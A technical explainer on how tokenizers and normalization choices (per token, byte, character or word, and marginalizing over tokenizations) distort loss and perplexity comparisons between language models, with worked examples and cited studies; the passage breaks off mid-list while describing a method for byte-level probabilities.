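# How tokenization and normalization distort loss comparisons between language models

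## Tokens, loss and perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published curves of their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text. Laboratories had mostly kept this number private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss and base shared safety standards on it, so it is now important to know whether two laboratories' figures are comparable.

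A language model is a program, these days a large neural network, that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of a word, and the model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the network, often many billions of them) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This is next-token prediction, and it makes up the first phase of training, called pretraining. To generate text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

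### Where tokens come from

A tokenizer splits text into units called tokens before a language model reads it. These could be whole words, but people keep making new ones. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) addressed this problem in translation systems, whose vocabularies were typically limited to 30,000 to 50,000 words. That limit suits German poorly, because German joins existing words to form new ones, such as the word for a sewage treatment plant, which combines three. Single characters would cover everything but make sequences very long. The paper instead adapted byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method from 1994, and most large language models since then have used some version of it.

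The procedure starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for a set number of merges. The vocabulary then holds the original characters plus one new entry per merge. Sennrich and colleagues print the code with a dictionary of four words: *low* (which occurs five times), *lower* (twice), *newest* (six times) and *widest* (three times). The pair *e* and *s* occurs nine times and no other pair is more frequent, so *es* is the first new symbol. Next come *est*, *est* with an end-of-word mark, *lo*, and *low*. After these five merges, the tokenizer can split *lowest*, which isn't in the dictionary, into *low* and *est*.

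Common words therefore tend to end up as single tokens and rare ones as several pieces. Where exactly the cuts fall depends on which text the builders counted and when they stopped, so two tokenizers will often cut the same sentence differently. Take "The perplexing cat sat on the mat." GPT-4's tokenizer makes nine tokens of it, as *TokenizationExamples* (2026), a notebook on the University of North Carolina at Charlotte's website, shows:

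The | perplex | ing | cat | sat | on | the | mat | .

(The space before a word travels with the word.) A tokenizer with no fusions at all, one token per character, makes 34.

Two tokenizers from the same company can also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Sanders (2022), in *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, tested OpenAI's tokenizers on the string "2 + 2 = 4". GPT-3's produced five tokens and GPT-4's produced seven, because GPT-4's makes the spaces before the last two digits separate tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer doesn't always produce more tokens, though. It split a Japanese birthday greeting into nine, compared with 14 for GPT-3's.

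### From probabilities to loss

A model's score on a text starts from the probability it gives to the text as a whole. The chain rule of probability breaks that into steps:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_N) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

Each factor is one next-token prediction: the probability of a token given everything before it. For a text of any length the product is absurdly small. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum, a minus sign makes the sum positive, and dividing by the number of tokens N gives an average:

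loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)]

Cross-entropy and log-perplexity are other names for the same figure. Perplexity itself is the exponential of the loss, e^loss.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives the four words these (made-up) probabilities:

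| Token | Probability given the words before | −ln p (nats) | −log₂ p (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/16 | 2.77 | 4 |
| really | 1/32 | 3.47 | 5 |
| like | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| chocolate | 1/8 | 2.08 | 3 |
| Whole sentence | 1/16,384 | 9.70 | 14 |
| Average per token | | 2.43 | 3.5 |

The loss is 2.43 nats per token, so the perplexity is e^2.43, or about 11.4. Perplexity is usually interpreted this way: a model that spread its probability evenly over 11.4 tokens at every step would have the same perplexity.

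The two right-hand columns show the same quantity in different units. Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Machine-learning papers mostly report loss in nats, while work on compression uses bits. Perplexity is the same in either unit, since e^2.43 and 2^3.5 are equal up to rounding.

Small differences in loss can mean large differences in probability. If one model's loss is 0.1 nats per token lower than another's on the same tokens, it gives the actual next token about 10.5% more probability on geometric average. Over a thousand tokens, that compounds to a factor of e^100. Loss also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Assigning zero probability to a single token that actually occurs makes the loss infinite, however good the other predictions are. Ivanov's extreme example, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, is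 a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable.

### Prediction as compression

The bits in the table are the same bits that measure file sizes. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem of 1948 states that no lossless code for a source of text can use fewer bits on average than the source's entropy, which is the expected value of −log₂ p under the source's true probabilities. Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, so a compressor has to rely on a model's probabilities instead. The expected number of bits is then the cross-entropy between source and model, which is never lower than the entropy. The loss on a test text is an estimate of this cross-entropy. Nobody expects loss to reach zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable even for a perfect predictor.

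Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) describe in *Language Modeling Is Compression* how arithmetic coding can turn any predictor into a compressor. For the chocolate sentence, the encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a share as wide as its probability. It keeps the share for *I*, which is 1/16 wide, divides that among all possible second tokens, and keeps the share for *really*, which is 1/512 wide. After *like* and *chocolate*, the remaining interval is 1/16,384 wide. Any number inside it identifies the sentence, and writing one down takes about 14 binary digits, because each digit halves the range of possible numbers. A receiver with a copy of the same model recovers the text token by token by repeating the divisions and checking which share contains the number. The overhead is at most two bits, however long the text is.

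A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding a letter to a file makes the compressed version n bits longer, the compressor in effect gives that letter a probability of 2^−n, so a letter that adds few bits is a likely one. Delétang and colleagues used the compression program gzip in this way to fill in the missing halves of pictures, though the results were much noisier than those from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind. Pachocki also treats compression and prediction as equivalent when he describes modern AI as mostly a matter of training a compressor, or predictor, on a very large body of data and then using the result.

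A model assigns every text a code length, the total number of bits it needs to encode that text. Chinchilla's code length for the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia file was 8.3% of the original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. (Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, which lowers its figure.) For random bytes, which nothing can compress, the figure was 100.8%. These percentages leave out the model itself, which the receiver must already have. When Delétang and colleagues included the parameters, the "compressed" Wikipedia file took up 140 times as much space as the original. Loss also leaves out the model's size. That is reasonable for a measure of prediction, but it means that a low loss is not evidence that the model and the encoded text together take up little space.

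**Reported loss is a code length divided by a count that someone chose.** Suppose a different tokenizer splits *chocolate* into *choc* and *olate*, and the model gives these pieces probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2. Their product is 1/8, as before, so the sentence's code length is still 14 bits. But that length is now divided by five tokens instead of four. The loss drops from 2.43 to 1.94 nats per token and the perplexity from 11.3 to 7.0, although the model predicts the sentence just as well as before.

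A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary splits a text into fewer tokens, but each token is harder to predict because there are more options. Delétang and colleagues note that in theory these two effects should cancel, because tokenization loses no information. This holds for the code length of the whole text, but loss per token still rises because it is an average, which doesn't reflect the smaller number of tokens. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would mean that the two models' losses on the same text are divided by different token counts.

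The code length is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on which text the testers chose, how they cleaned it, how much preceding text the model was given for each prediction, and whether the passage was in the model's training data.

### Why laboratories quote loss for base models

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Post-training then turns it into the assistants and reasoning models that people use. Developers fine-tune the base model on example answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass a check. Published losses are normally those of the base model. For example, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, describes OpenAI's curve as covering the base models of 13 systems.

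The main reason is that post-training aims at something other than prediction and makes prediction worse. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared two families of open models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They measured perplexity on nine collections of text, from web pages and scientific papers to chat transcripts. The post-trained versions consistently had higher perplexity than their base models, even on the chat transcripts, which are close to what post-training is supposed to teach. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on the same texts to see whether the post-trained models could recover the lost ability, but those models still did worse.

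Post-training seems to concentrate probability on a narrow set of continuations. When Li and colleagues had post-trained models score their own writing, the top candidate for the next token got a probability of nearly 0.9 on average, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On their own output, the post-trained models in fact had the *lower* perplexity. A post-trained model's loss therefore depends heavily on whose text it is predicting, and is a poor measure of how much the model learned in pretraining. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites related earlier findings that calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur, gets worse over the course of post-training.

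The base model's loss is a cleaner measurement, but it captures less of what the finished model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He stresses that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Raschka similarly notes that OpenAI's chart shows next-token prediction, not success at tasks, though he finds it striking how well the two still correlate.

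Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with open weights (parameters anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026. He estimated that, at a fixed base-model perplexity, scores on a combined index of capability benchmarks rose 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open-weight models overall. This suggests that base-model loss doesn't capture everything of interest, but the sample is small and Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading laboratories' closed models.

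### Training compute

Loss usually appears alongside a second number, training compute: how many arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it took to train the model. A rule of thumb gives a decent estimate from two facts about the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The rule leaves out some of the computation that relates distant parts of a long text. For networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, the count should include only the active ones. The rule covers only pretraining, so the compute used for reinforcement learning is additional.

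By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP at the same size would take about 170 trillion tokens. Real figures are scarce. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often far less.

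The tokenizer also affects this number, because the rule measures training text in tokens. If one tokenizer splits a text into 10% fewer tokens than another, a single pass over that text takes 10% less compute for a model with the same number of active parameters.

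## Loss per token, per byte, per character and per word

The usual way to keep the tokenizer from affecting the divisor is to divide by a length measured on the text itself, such as its number of bytes. The example sentence "I really like chocolate" had a code length of 14 bits. It takes up 23 bytes in UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, so its loss is 14/23, or about 0.61 bits per byte. This figure stays the same however the tokenizer splits the sentence, as long as the model gives the sentence the same probability.

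### Definitions and conversions

Let L be a model's code length in nats for a text, and let N, B, C and W be the text's token, byte, character and word counts.

| Measure | Definition | From loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | L / N | – |
| Bits per byte | L / (B × ln 2) | (N / B) × loss / ln 2 |
| Bits per character | L / (C × ln 2) | (N / C) × loss / ln 2 |
| Perplexity per byte | e^(L / B) | e^(loss × N / B) |
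| Perplexity per word | e^(L / W) | e^(loss × N / W) |

N / B is the number of tokens per byte. Many sources quote the inverse, bytes per token, which you divide by instead of multiplying. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. Mistaking nats per byte for bits per byte makes a model's loss look 31% lower than it is.

The conversion follows from an identity in *From Characters to Tokens* (2025): tokens × bits per token = bytes × bits per byte. Both sides equal the code length that one model assigns to one text, so the identity doesn't imply that two models assign the same code length to that text.

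The score for a test set with many documents is the summed numerator divided by the summed denominator, as in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues, 2018). Averaging the scores of individual documents gives a different result. For example, a 100-byte note at 1 bit per byte and a 900-byte article at 0.5 have a combined loss of 0.55 bits per byte, but the average of their scores is 0.75.

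### The Pile's convention

Bits per byte became common through the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of mostly English text that EleutherAI assembled for training and testing models. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) prefer it to perplexity because it doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text, and to bits per character because "character" is ambiguous in Unicode. The French flag emoji, for instance, looks like one character but consists of two Unicode code points, and it takes eight bytes in UTF-8 whichever way the characters are counted.

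On the Pile, GPT-2's tokenizer produces 0.29335 tokens per byte, or about 3.4 bytes per token. That is enough to convert the published scores back into losses. Gao and colleagues report 0.7177 bits per byte for the largest GPT-3 model, which uses the same tokenizer as GPT-2:

loss = 0.7177 × 0.693 / 0.29335 ≈ 1.70 nats per token

This corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.5. The largest GPT-2 model scored 1.0468 bits per byte, which is about 2.47 nats per token and a perplexity of 11.9. These conversions are approximate because the scores come from a tenth of the test data, while the ratio describes the whole Pile. The ratio also varies with the kind of text. OpenAI built GPT-2's tokenizer from web pages, and its tokens cover fewer bytes on average in program code and mathematics, so a conversion needs the ratio for the test text itself.

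The units can change even within a single table. One model that Gao and colleagues trained scores 0.9433 bits per byte on the Pile's test set and a perplexity of 5.59 per GPT-2 token on WikiText (a set of Wikipedia articles). Its score on LAMBADA (a test of predicting how a passage ends) is a perplexity of 12.78, which covers only the last token of each passage. Only the Pile score can be compared with a result from a model with another tokenizer without conversion.

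Later researchers have often kept the convention. EleutherAI's evaluation software reports bits per byte, along with perplexity per byte and per word, according to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit text from many sources, uses bits per byte when the models' vocabularies have to differ. *Byte Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to 18,523 held-out documents.

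*SuperBPE* (2025) illustrates why researchers need to measure loss per byte. The paper compares an ordinary tokenizer with one whose tokens can span several words, using 8-billion-parameter models trained with equal compute. The two models reached 0.7465 and 0.7482 bits per byte, respectively, which is nearly a tie. The second model would have looked worse on loss per token, because each of its predictions covers more text.

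### How a ranking reverses

Suppose that model A has a loss of 1.90 nats per token and its tokenizer averages 4.5 bytes per token on some text, while model B has a loss of 1.75 and averages 3.9. B looks better, with a perplexity of 5.8 against 6.7. The conversion gives:

A: 1.90 / (4.5 × 0.693) ≈ 0.609 bits per byte

B: 1.75 / (3.9 × 0.693) ≈ 0.647 bits per byte

So A is the better predictor of this text. If the text is a million bytes long, A makes about 222,000 predictions and B about 256,000. B needs fewer bits per prediction, but it makes so many more predictions that its code length is about 647,000 bits, 6% longer than A's 609,000.

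B would need a loss below 1.90 × 3.9 / 4.5, or about 1.65 nats per token, to overtake A. More generally, a model whose tokens are 15% longer can have a loss per token up to 15% higher and still encode the text in fewer bits. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used library of open models, warns that tokenization directly affects perplexity. But readers need both models' ratios of bytes per token to work out whether the effect is large enough to change a ranking.

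### Byte-level models

The distortion is especially large for a byte-level model, which treats every byte as a token. In the earlier example, *chocolate* had a loss of 3 bits as a single token. With the space before it, the word is ten bytes long. If a byte-level model gives the word the same probability, 3 bits is the total loss for ten predictions, and the average is 0.21 nats per token instead of 2.08. Most of the loss comes from the first letters. After *choco*, the *l* is nearly certain, and many such easy predictions pull the average down.

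*Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2019) reports a byte-level model with about 800 million parameters, trained on the One Billion Word benchmark, a collection of shuffled sentences. It scored 0.874 bits per byte, which is a loss of 0.61 nats per token. An earlier model that predicted whole words had a perplexity of 23.0 per word on the same benchmark, or 3.14 nats per token. The losses per token differ by a factor of five, but the two models predict the text equally well. The test set has 826,189 bytes and 159,658 words, an average of 5.17 bytes per word, so the byte-level model's loss is 0.874 × 5.17 = 4.52 bits per word, which is also a perplexity of 23.0.

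Loss per token favours small vocabularies even before training starts. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that an untrained model spreads its probability about evenly over its vocabulary, so its loss is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. That is 5.5 nats per token for a vocabulary of 256 byte values, 10.8 for one of 50,000 tokens and 12.2 for one of 200,000.

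### How perplexity stretches a gap

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so if two models' losses differ by d nats per unit, their perplexities differ by a factor of e^d. The same gap in code length gives a larger d when the unit is larger, which makes the difference between the models look larger.

Choe and colleagues list results that show how much the choice of unit matters. An earlier, smaller byte-level model scored 1.033 bits per byte on the same benchmark, compared with 0.874 for theirs, so it needs 18% more bits. The earlier model's perplexity per byte is 12% higher (2.05 against 1.83), but its perplexity per word is 77% higher (40.6 against 23.0). All three percentages are correct and describe the same two models on the same text, but a reader who sees only the 77% will probably think the improvement is much bigger than it is.

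Byte-level perplexities have the opposite problem, because they are all so close together that differences look small. *zip2zip* (2025) tests a method for adapting a model's tokenization while it runs, and every perplexity per byte it reports for two models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family is between 1.47 and 2.00. On one multilingual collection, the method raised a model's figure from 1.88 to 2.00. The paper calls the overall increase modest. This one is 6% in perplexity per byte and 10% in bits, but if the tokens there averaged four bytes, it would be 28% in perplexity per token, from 12.5 to 16.

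### What counts as a word

Perplexity per word is intuitively appealing. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) argues that people find uncertainty about a whole word easier to interpret than uncertainty about a byte or a fragment. But the number of words in a text depends on the counting rule. "The perplexing cat sat on the mat." has seven words if you split it at the spaces, eight if the full stop counts separately, and nine if you also count an end-of-sentence mark. If a model's code length for the sentence, including the end mark, is 30 bits, its perplexity per word is 19.5, 13.5 or 10.1 under these three rules.

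The word count for the One Billion Word test set includes end-of-sentence marks. If a different rule gave 10% fewer words, the same model's perplexity would rise from 23.0 to 32.6. Researchers can avoid this problem by agreeing on a word count. For PG-19, a collection of books from before 1919, they use the dataset builders' count of 6,966,499 words in the test set, as *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) explains. This makes PG-19 results comparable with each other, but not with per-word perplexities on other texts whose words were counted differently.

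### Mielke's argument

Some researchers used to treat models with different tokenizations as simply incomparable. Mielke, in *Fair comparisons for generative language models*, recalls finding a paper whose authors said they couldn't compare their results with earlier work for this reason, and starting a blog post in anger. Sabrina Mielke, then a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, published the post in April 2019 as *Can you compare perplexity across different segmentations?* Her answer was yes, after a conversion. The argument runs roughly as follows:

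1. Both models score the same text, character for character.
2. Each tokenizer is reversible: the tokens determine the text exactly. The probability of the tokens can therefore stand for a probability of the text.
3. Each model then has a code length for the text, and these code lengths are comparable however many tokens each model used.
4. Dividing both code lengths by the same number preserves their order.
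5. So perplexities are comparable once they share a divisor that doesn't depend on either tokenizer.

The requirement of identical text is easy to break by accident. If one laboratory strips out formatting before the test and another doesn't, their models are tested on different text, and no choice of divisor will make the losses comparable.

Reversibility matters because discarding information can improve the score but never worsen it. If a tokenizer converts everything to lower case, its model never has to distinguish *Polish* from *polish*. The probability it assigns to *polish* covers both spellings, so its code length omits the bits needed to encode the capital letter. Replacing rare words with a single unknown-word symbol has the same effect. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires models that predict the entire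 string.

Even with a reversible tokenizer, several token sequences can spell the same text. Mielke and colleagues count only the canonical one, so the code length they compute is an upper bound on the model's true code length.

The shared divisor can be almost any unit of text. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) uses words. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) uses characters and describes the choice as arbitrary. Dividing by characters made it possible to rank models of an English New Testament that used very different units. The best model split words with Morfessor, a program that looks for meaningful parts such as stems and endings, and had a perplexity per character of 2.40. A character-level model scored 2.56, and a model with about 5,000 byte-pair merges scored 2.59.

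*Block-Recurrent Transformers* treats comparisons by perplexity per word or bits per character as valid only between models with the same tokenizer and vocabulary. Its disagreement with Mielke is mostly about the purpose of the comparison. The paper aims to judge a new network design, and a better score might come from the vocabulary rather than the design.

Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models illustrate the worry. With one token per byte, an untrained model scores 8 bits per byte. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and GPT-2's ratio of tokens to bytes, it would score about 4.6. Neither network has learned anything, and the difference comes from the tokenizer, whose vocabulary already reflects which strings are common. Mielke's argument still holds, because the second system does encode the text in fewer bits. But bits per byte ranks whole systems, tokenizer included, and doesn't separate the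 tokenizer's contribution from the network's.

### One text, one ranking

A fixed text has a fixed number of bytes, characters and words. Bits per byte and bits per character are therefore the code length multiplied by a positive constant, and perplexity per byte or per word increases with code length, so none of these measures can change the order of two models. *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity* (2024) works through the algebra for characters and finds that exponentiating the per-character score also preserves the ranking.

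Here are models A and B again, on a million-byte text with 980,000 characters and 180,000 words:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token (nats) | 1.90 | 1.75 | B |
| Code length (bits) | 609,000 | 647,000 | A |
| Bits per byte | 0.609 | 0.647 | A |
| Bits per character | 0.622 | 0.661 | A |
| Perplexity per byte | 1.53 | 1.57 | A |
| Perplexity per word | 10.4 | 12.1 | A |

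The unigram-normalized loss also corrects for tokenization, but it does not belong in this group. It is a model's loss per token minus that of a trivial model that uses only how often each token occurs. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that this equals the difference between the two models' losses per byte, multiplied by the tokenizer's ratio of bytes to tokens, so it still depends on that ratio.

A 2024 study of vocabulary size reported a correlation of 0.989 between unigram-normalized loss and bits per character. A reanalysis of 56 results from the study found that nearly all of this correlation came from mixing small and large models. With the differences between model sizes removed, the correlation was 0.057. Bits per character was lowest at the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens, for every model size, while unigram-normalized loss was lowest somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens.

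The choice between bytes and characters can change which model scores better when a comparison involves more than one text, because the number of bytes per character differs between scripts. Suppose an English text and a Russian text each have 1,000 characters, which take up 1,000 bytes in English and 1,800 in Russian. Model C encodes the English in 800 bits and the Russian in 1,000, while model D uses 900 and 850. If you average the two texts' scores in bits per byte, C is better, at 0.68 to D's 0.69. In bits per character, D is better, at 0.875 to C's 0.90. Dividing the total code length by the total number of bytes or characters avoids the contradiction. D is then better in either unit, because it uses 1,750 bits in total and C uses 1,800.

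## One text, many tokenizations

All of these measures start from a code length, which the usual calculation slightly overestimates. A tokenizer turns a text into one sequence of tokens, the canonical tokenization, and the standard score is the probability of that sequence. But other token sequences nearly always spell the same text, and the model assigns them some probability too. The probability of the text itself, called the marginal probability, is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that spell it.

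### A three-letter example

Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, illustrate this with a vocabulary of six tokens: *a*, *ab*, *b*, *c*, *ca* and *cab*. These can spell the string *cab* in four ways. Suppose that the tokenizer always produces the single token *cab*, and that a model gives the four sequences these (made-up) probabilities:

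| Tokenization | Probability | −log₂ p (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| cab (canonical) | 0.240 | 2.06 |
| ca, b | 0.006 | 7.38 |
| c, ab | 0.003 | 8.38 |
| c, a, b | 0.001 | 9.97 |
| All four together | 0.250 | 2.00 |

The canonical code length is 2.06 bits and the true code length is 2.00. The first is an upper bound on the second for any model and any text, because the true probability is the canonical probability plus other terms that can't be negative, and a larger probability means a shorter code. The gap is −log₂ of the canonical sequence's share of the total probability. Here that share is 96%, so the gap is 0.06 bits.

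In a long text, the canonical spelling's share of the probability can be small and still have little effect on the loss. Suppose a text has 1,000 words, and the canonical spelling gets 99.9% of each word's probability, independently of the others. Its share for the whole text is then 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so most of the probability belongs to non-canonical sequences. But leaving those sequences out adds only 1.4 bits to a code length of 4,500 bits (at 4.5 bits per word), which makes the loss 0.03% too high.

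It may seem odd that a model gives these sequences any probability, since its training text never contains them. The reason is mostly mechanical, as Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, explain. The last step of the network turns scores into probabilities that can be tiny but never exactly zero. (A model trained directly on bytes, like those in *Byte Language Models*, doesn't have this problem, because a text has only one spelling in bytes.)

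### Estimating the sum

There are far too many tokenizations to get the marginal probability by listing them all and adding up their probabilities. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count 52 tokenizations of the word *Tokens* with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2, and more than 10^267 of their paper's abstract.

A computer can quickly count the tokenizations by storing them as paths in a compact diagram. Summing their probabilities is harder because a language model's probability for a token depends on every token before it. Two paths that reach the same point in the text through different tokens need separate runs of the model, so the computation can't be shared between them. Geh and colleagues prove that computing the exact sum is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT problem (a standard type of logic puzzle), and nobody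 knows a fast method for that.

Researchers use importance sampling instead. They draw K tokenizations at random from a distribution Q that is easier to handle, called the proposal, and average a ratio:

p(text) ≈ (1/K) × [P(T₁)/Q(T₁) + … + P(T_K)/Q(T_K)]

P is the model's probability for a tokenization, and dividing by Q corrects for how often the proposal draws it. Suppose the proposal for *cab* draws the canonical tokenization 90% of the time and the other three 5%, 3% and 2% of the time. The P/Q ratios are 0.267, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.05, and their average, weighted by how often each is drawn, is exactly 0.25. If the proposal matched the model's shares (96%, 2.4%, 1.2% and 0.4%), the ratio would be 0.25 on every draw and a single sample would be enough.

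A bad proposal rarely draws the tokenizations that carry most of the probability, so it usually underestimates the marginal probability. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) reports an estimator that gave a perplexity of 206.9 on German web text, where the canonical score was 194.0. The true marginal perplexity can't be above the canonical one, so that estimate is wrong. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) found that importance sampling also often underestimates the marginal badly on more recent models. A safer option is to add up the probabilities of distinct tokenizations, starting with the canonical one, because each addition brings the total closer to the true probability without exceeding it.

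### How large the gap is

The most detailed measurements are early ones, made on models that are now outdated. Cao and Rimell trained an English and a German model on news, then drew 128 tokenizations of each test document. On English news from the same source, perplexity per word fell from 22.62 to 22.56 when they counted the extra tokenizations. On abstracts of scientific papers, which were much less like the training text, it fell from 179.2 to 175.9. The paper reports this as a 1.9% improvement, the largest in the study, but that figure is for perplexity. The loss fell by about 0.4%, from 5.19 to 5.17 nats per word.

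They also found why most alternative tokenizations contribute so little. When a word appeared a second time in an abstract, its loss averaged 4.0 nats if it was split the same way as before and 14.9 nats if it was split differently, compared with 9.9 nats at its first appearance. The model could copy a sequence of tokens but mostly failed to recognize the same word when it was split differently. On these abstracts, only about five of the 128 tokenizations made a real difference to the sum.

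Cao and Rimell's estimator needed a particular kind of tokenizer, one that assigns probabilities to different ways of splitting a text. Chirkova and colleagues built one that works with any tokenizer. It divides the text into blocks, which are roughly words, and has the language model score up to 128 tokenizations of each block. It picks one in proportion to the scores and moves on to the next block. They drew 30 tokenizations for each passage of 800 tokens, using GPT-2 and a small version of BLOOM, a multilingual open model. The gaps, as a percentage of bits per character, were:

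| Text | GPT-2 (126 million parameters) | BLOOM (1.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 0.45% | – |
| English news | 0.30% | about 0.5% |
| Twitter posts | 1.56% | 1.32% |
| Transcribed speeches | 1.99% | 0.23% |
| French | – | 0.10% |
| Chinese | – | 0.46% |
| Urdu | – | 1.00% |
| Basque | – | 1.31% |
| Python code | – | 0.56% |
| C++ code | – | 0.98% |

The gap is negligible for French, small for news, and larger for tweets and for languages that were scarce in the training data. Rare words seem to cause much of it. In the Wikipedia text, the procedure chose the canonical tokenization more than 99.9% of the time for 90% of blocks, which were words such as *larger* and *resemble*. It did so less than half the time for 0.7% of blocks, which were words such as *temnospondyls* and *semiaquatic*.

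Geh and colleagues found words for which the canonical tokenization isn't the most likely one. Gemma, a family of open models from Google, assigns 52% of the probability of *tongueless* to *tongue* plus *less*, and 47% to the canonical three-piece split. For the invented word *Hypnopaturist*, the canonical tokenization gets 0.04% and another gets 99.5%, so scoring only the canonical one overstates the word's code length by about 11 bits. But such words are too uncommon to matter much. On strings from a question-answering test, the estimated marginal was never meaningfully higher than the canonical probability for Llama 2, Gemma or Mamba, which uses a different kind of network.

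The 2025 papers tested somewhat newer models. Pohl and colleagues studied Llama 2 and Gemma 3 and again found most of the probability on the canonical tokenization. Much of the rest was on close neighbours, such as the canonical sequence with one token split in two.

Cao and Rimell want to count the probability a model puts on non-canonical sequences, because they think the marginal better reflects the model's knowledge. Vieira and colleagues (2025) regard that probability as a mistake, since the tokenizer can't produce those sequences, so they remove it and scale up the rest. On sentences from the Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text, this lowered the loss of three Llama 3 models by 0.5% to 0.9%. That is about the same size as the marginal gap, though it is a different quantity. The reduction was 1.5 bits per sentence for the 1-billion-parameter model and 1.4 bits for the 8-billion-parameter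 one, so there is no clear sign, at least in this small range, that the misplaced probability disappears as models grow.

Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) report a result far out of line with the rest in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*. They estimated marginal losses for four open models on the first 4,000 bytes of a Wikipedia test set, and these were 16% to 19% below the canonical losses. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the canonical loss was 0.66 bits per byte and the marginal loss was 0.53. They attribute the gap to the models giving substantial probability to non-canonical tokenizations, one of which is often the most likely tokenization.

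That result is hard to reconcile with the other measurements. A reduction of 0.13 bits per byte is about 500 bits over a passage of perhaps 800 words. To produce it, the canonical tokenization would need to hold an average of only about 65% of each word's probability, whereas Chirkova and colleagues found that it held above 99.9% for most words. The models and texts differ, and 4,000 bytes is a small sample, but neither seems enough to explain so large a gap. I would want to see the result replicated before relying on it.

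### Turning a token model into a byte model

A related problem is getting a probability for the next byte from a model that predicts tokens. Next-byte probabilities would put models with different vocabularies on a common scale at every position in a text, so researchers could compare or even average their predictions. They can't simply tokenize the text so far and add up the probabilities of all tokens that start with a given byte, because that assumes a token ends exactly where the text so far ends.

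Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, give a method that avoids the assumption. Their example is the text *yummy*, and the steps are:

1. Take each possible ending of the text (*y*, *my*, *mmy* and so on) and look up every token in the vocabulary that starts with it. The token may run past the end of the text.
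2. Tokenize whatever comes before that ending in the normal way, and attach the token.
3. Turn the result back into text and tokenize it again. If this gives a different sequence, the tokenizer could never have produced it, so discard it.
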